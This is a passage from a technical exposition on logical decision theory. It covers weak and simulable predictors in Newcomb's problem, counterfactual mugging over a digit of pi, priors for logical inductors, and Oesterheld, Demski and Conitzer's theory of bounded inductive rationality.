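It isn't obvious that surgery does better against the weak predictor. The forecast depends on the agent's credence, so the surgical agent takes one box only if the graph places that credence downstream of the algorithm's output, and otherwise takes both. Demski accepts that agents in formal models of FDT-like theories take both boxes more often than the theories' supporters would like.

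Some predictors may be so weak that taking both boxes is right. MacAskill imagined one who predicts from nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. A Scottish agent already knows what the forecast will be. Demski suggested that if a shared influence explains the habit, such as a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children, then one Scot's different choice might be correlated with different choices by that 10%, which may be too few to change the forecast. On Demski's view, not every correlation between an act and a forecast gives a logical decision theorist reason to take one box.

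### When the agent can simulate the predictor

In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, the agent earns less because it has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor looks for a short proof that the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box if it finds one. The agent can run this whole search before choosing. Once it has seen the result, it treats the contents of the box as fixed and takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. There is then no valid proof that it takes one box, so the opaque box is empty and it gets $1,000. A simpler agent that takes one box without running the search gets $1,000,000.

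Ordinary conditioning can still give the better answer if the agent uses the beliefs it had before the simulation and conditions on the policy "take one box, whatever the simulation shows". If the agent could already recognise that the predictor can easily prove that the agent follows this policy, then a full box is very likely given the policy. The agent must therefore choose its policy after it understands the problem but before it works out the forecast.

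A predictor with more computing power than the agent is easier to deal with, but conditioning can go wrong there too. Suppose the predictor uses stronger axioms than the agent and fills the opaque box if it proves that the agent takes one box. If the agent is more confident that it will take one box than that those axioms are consistent, taking both boxes would mainly be evidence that the axioms are inconsistent. Inconsistent axioms prove every statement, including that the agent takes one box, so the predictor would fill the opaque box. The agent may therefore expect $1,001,000 from taking both. As in Troll Bridge, the agent evaluates an act using a case in which someone's logic is inconsistent, and here the error occurs even though the agent is uncertain about logic from the start.

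### A mugging about a digit of π

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Vladimir Nesov replaced the coin in counterfactual mugging with a mathematical fact. A predictor announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of π is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid in the even case.

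Let p be the agent's prior probability that the digit is even. A policy of paying is worth 10,000(1 − p) − 100p dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. When p is one half, paying is worth $4,950, as it was with the coin. Paying remains better than refusing until p reaches about 99%. If the prior already includes the digit, then p = 1 and the agent refuses.

The agent's choice does not affect the digits of π, just as it does not affect the coin, so conditioning on the policy and FDT's graph surgery on the policy give the same figures. Payers and refusers therefore disagree about the prior, and neither method settles that disagreement.

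Refusing to pay looks worse from the designer's point of view. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes a weak agent that has to write a stronger one. The weak agent can't calculate the digit, so it wants its successor to pay. The successor finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 and refuses, unless its designer has prevented this. The notes suggest that a good agent would use a "logical prior" inherited from its less capable creators when it faces the mugging, but would calculate the digit if someone offered it a simple bet on it.

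Few people would apply this to every mathematical fact. Dai asked Nesov whether the agent should still pay if the predictor replaced the digit with the number 0, which is obviously even. Some researchers would base the agent's early beliefs on a small amount of computation, proportional to the length of the question. The agent would then refuse to pay when the fact is trivial and pay when it concerns a remote digit. The limit on computation is somewhat arbitrary, but it doesn't rise just because the agent later gets a faster computer.

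Dai also objected that there may be no objective answer to what an agent "would do if the digit were even". Nesov imagined that the predictor finds the part of the agent's program that calculates the digit, replaces it with a false answer, and runs the rest. Dai replied that the result depends on the predictor's own code, and that an agent who knew this code would rewrite itself to get the reward. If the question is instead what the agent would do on being *told* that the digit is even, it has a clear answer, because the predictor can run the agent's program on that input.

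The difference affects the value of knowing the digit. Suppose the agent works out the digit before choosing its policy, and consider its average winnings over many such muggings, half of them with odd digits:

- The predictor might leave the agent's calculation alone in its what-if. When the digit is odd, the agent can safely adopt a policy of paying, because it knows that nobody will collect, and it wins $10,000. When the digit is even, it refuses. Its average is $5,000, which is $50 more than an ignorant agent gets.
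- The predictor might replace the calculation, as Nesov proposed. When the digit is odd, the agent in the what-if calculates that it is even and refuses, so the real agent wins nothing. It also wins nothing when the digit is even, so its average is $0.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that for some logical inductors, the what-if about a digit of π has no clean definition. Their traders may calculate π in countless ways, some of them encrypted or not yet invented. To make every calculation give a false digit, the predictor would have to falsify more and more of mathematics. If it alters only the obvious calculations, it may reward one inductor and not another just because the first uses a calculation the predictor overlooked. The post concludes that the problem is unfair, and that such cases have more to do with controlling the predictor's computation than with caring about impossible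 worlds.

### How much should the prior know?

Knowing more logic made the agent poorer when it could simulate the predictor, and could make it either richer or poorer in the mugging. *Doubts about Updatelessness* proposes that in such cases the agent should first update on everything that stays the same in the predictor's counterfactual, then choose a policy for the rest. Learning what stays the same can't reduce the agent's expected winnings, because it can always ignore that information.

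Demski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a mugging that uses a biased coin. The agent doesn't know the bias, and every bias is equally likely. It watches some practice tosses before the one that counts. On heads it is asked for $10, and on tails it may win $100. Let h be the agent's probability of heads after the practice tosses.

In one version, the predictor asks what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw. Paying is then worth 100(1 − h) − 10h dollars, so the agent should pay only if h is below 10/11. In the other version, the chance of winning depends on how often the agent would pay across all the practice tosses it might have seen. Deciding to pay after one particular set of tosses adds (50 − 10h) dollars times the probability of that set. This is positive for every h, so the agent should always pay. UDT gives both answers from the same prior by ordinary conditioning,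 and it acts as if it had updated on the tosses when the predictor updates too.

This works because the agent begins with a sensible prior about the coin, but no early stage of a logical inductor provides a comparable prior. Its prices can be almost anything in the first few days, and by a late stage they may already reflect the digit or the predictor's forecast. Choosing a stage in between is an unsolved problem that also arises in Demski's predictable exploration.

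Logical inductors also have no prior in the usual sense, because their later prices do not come from conditioning earlier ones on evidence. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how this can hurt an agent that knows a secret bit. The agent chooses between 5 and 10 points. If the bit is 1, it also gets up to 100 more points, depending on how strongly a powerful predictor expects it to take the 5 when the bit is 0. The best policy is to take the 10 if the bit is 1 and the 5 if it is 0, which gives an average of 57.5 points. But the agent sees the bit before choosing. The forecast doesn't affect its score if the bit is 0, and if the bit is 1 it can no longer affect what it would have done on seeing 0, so it learns to take the 10 almost every time and averages about 10 points. A Bayesian could choose a policy using its prior from before it saw the bit, but a logical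 inductor has no obvious way to do the same.

Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished idea of Sam Eisenstat's that might restore such a prior. In *Bayesian Logical Induction*, today's probabilities also cover statements such as "tomorrow's price list will be Q". Conditional on that statement, today's probability for any other statement must equal its price in Q. Today's probability for a statement must also equal the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by how likely each list is. A day of thinking then amounts to conditioning on the new price list, and a policy can assign an action to each possible list.

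These requirements are not enough. An agent can satisfy them by being certain that its prices will never change. Any change then has probability 0, and the ratio formula fails again. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further constraints would give UDT 1.0 a workable form, such as requiring an agent that believes something about all numbers to believe it about each particular number, however large. They have not yet proved that such constraints are enough.

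### Learning without conditional probabilities

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, drop logical omniscience without assigning probabilities to the agent's acts at all. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also has a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

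1. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested its advice often enough to show that it breaks its promises. More exactly, the total reward from these tests, minus the total promised, must fall without limit.

One can build such an agent by holding an auction among hypotheses before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, and the agent follows the highest bidder. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which lets it bid again later.

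For example, an agent might be offered option A, which pays ½ for certain, or option B, which pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would, like Contrary, do the opposite of whatever it predicted, so no prediction would be consistent. A learning agent avoids this because it never sees B pay anything. The hypothesis "choose A and expect ½" always proves correct, so the agent must eventually estimate that it will earn at least ½. It can earn that much only by choosing A nearly every time.

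By the same reasoning, the agent learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem, because it gets a large reward whenever it does so. Two such agents can also learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though the theory doesn't guarantee this. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally choose what EDT recommends on simple problems of this kind.

This gives the reduction claim less support than it seems to. The agent takes one box without dividing by the probability of its act, and the theory doesn't define what the agent would have received from an option it didn't take. Oesterheld and colleagues considered maximising expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities instead, but rejected this because of the problem with untaken actions. Exploration would help, but they did not want to require rational agents to act at random. They also write that decision theorists have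 not yet produced a formal account of the conditional probabilities that EDT needs in Newcomb-like problems.

The result for Newcomb's problem also depends on a strong predictor, because one-boxing must pay well whenever the agent does it, including when the agent is only testing a hypothesis. If a weak predictor fails to foresee the tests, the agent may find the opaque box empty on exactly those occasions. The hypothesis that recommends one-boxing would then have predicted too high a reward, and the agent could go on taking both boxes.
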